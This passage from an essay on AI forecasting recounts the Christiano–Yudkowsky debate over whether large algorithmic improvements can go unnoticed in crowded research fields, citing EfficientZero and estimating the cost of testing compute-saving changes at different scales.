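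Christiano did not think a fourfold improvement was extraordinary. He guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold on the same benchmark. Few people worked on learning from so little play, and MuZero, the DeepMind program that EfficientZero extended, had not been designed for it. Another research group had already improved learning by making a program predict its whole internal state, while MuZero predicted little more than rewards and moves. Combining that idea with MuZero's planning was an obvious step for anyone willing to do the programming.

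Beth Barnes, who took part in the discussion, was puzzled that DeepMind had not done it, since people were talking about the idea around 2018. If she was right, a simple and moderately valuable change went unused for about three years in a well-funded area. Although the change reduced the amount of play the program needed, Christiano expected the combination to require more computation, so it would not count as a compute saving.

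Christiano clarified his position in response to this case. He would be surprised by a giant jump in a field where many people were making slow, steady progress, and he expected many people to work on anything worth a lot of money. He thought that learning Atari games from little data was far less crowded than language modelling in 2021, and he expected the work that leads to powerful AI to be even more crowded than language modelling. Large applications that came from clever insights in uncrowded areas would be evidence against his view.

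Yudkowsky doubted that the number of people working on a problem was a good measure of how much they searched for improvements. He guessed that about 300 programmers worldwide worked on machine translation, but that most were applying existing methods to new languages or making a small change to beat the record by 1.2 per cent. He thought people could miss something "for arbitrarily long amounts of time". Christiano asked why, in that case, a surprise would be 50 per cent likely in the development of powerful AI but less than 10 per cent likely in translation.

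In the earlier conversation, Yudkowsky had given part of an answer, saying that many technical advances happen in places where investment was not "dense enough to guarantee overlap". His examples were the Wright brothers, who were a tiny part of all the work on travelling machines, and AlphaGo, whose team of about 15 was a tiny part of the software industry. He accepted that some industries, such as chipmaking, progress through many small steps, and he did not rule out that AI would become one of them, but he rejected treating this as the default.

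Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree largely about w. Christiano expects searches to overlap in valuable fields, which would make waits short and leave few large ideas missing. Yudkowsky suspects that thousands of people search the same few places, in which case waits elsewhere can be as long as in a field with hardly any searchers. The calculation with 100 teams shows that either can happen in fields with the same number of people.

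Events since 2021 fit Christiano somewhat better, at least in public research. He said that year that a twofold reduction in training time was "par for the course" when people at Google thought about architectures for a while, and that gains would eventually shrink, but not by 2024. The measured savings from the newest architecture changes are all smaller than twofold, and the largest simple gains of the period came from outside architecture. But this is weak evidence against a large surprise. If one large improvement turns up every 14 years on average, there is a 70 per cent chance of finding none in five years.

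If a change's saving grows as (C / 10²⁰)^0.2, the cost of testing it at each scale suggests how quickly people would notice it. At the price quoted for GPT-4-sized calculations, training with 10²¹ FLOP costs about $670 and would give a 1.6-fold saving, while training with 10²³ FLOP costs about $67,000 and would give a fourfold saving. A university group could find the first result and a start-up the second, so moderate savings would probably become public before anyone spent the $6.7 million needed to reach a tenfold saving. If the saving started only at 10²³ FLOP, these small groups would see no gain, and only a company with a large budget could discover the improvement. If that company kept its results private, its rivals would see the whole improvement at once.
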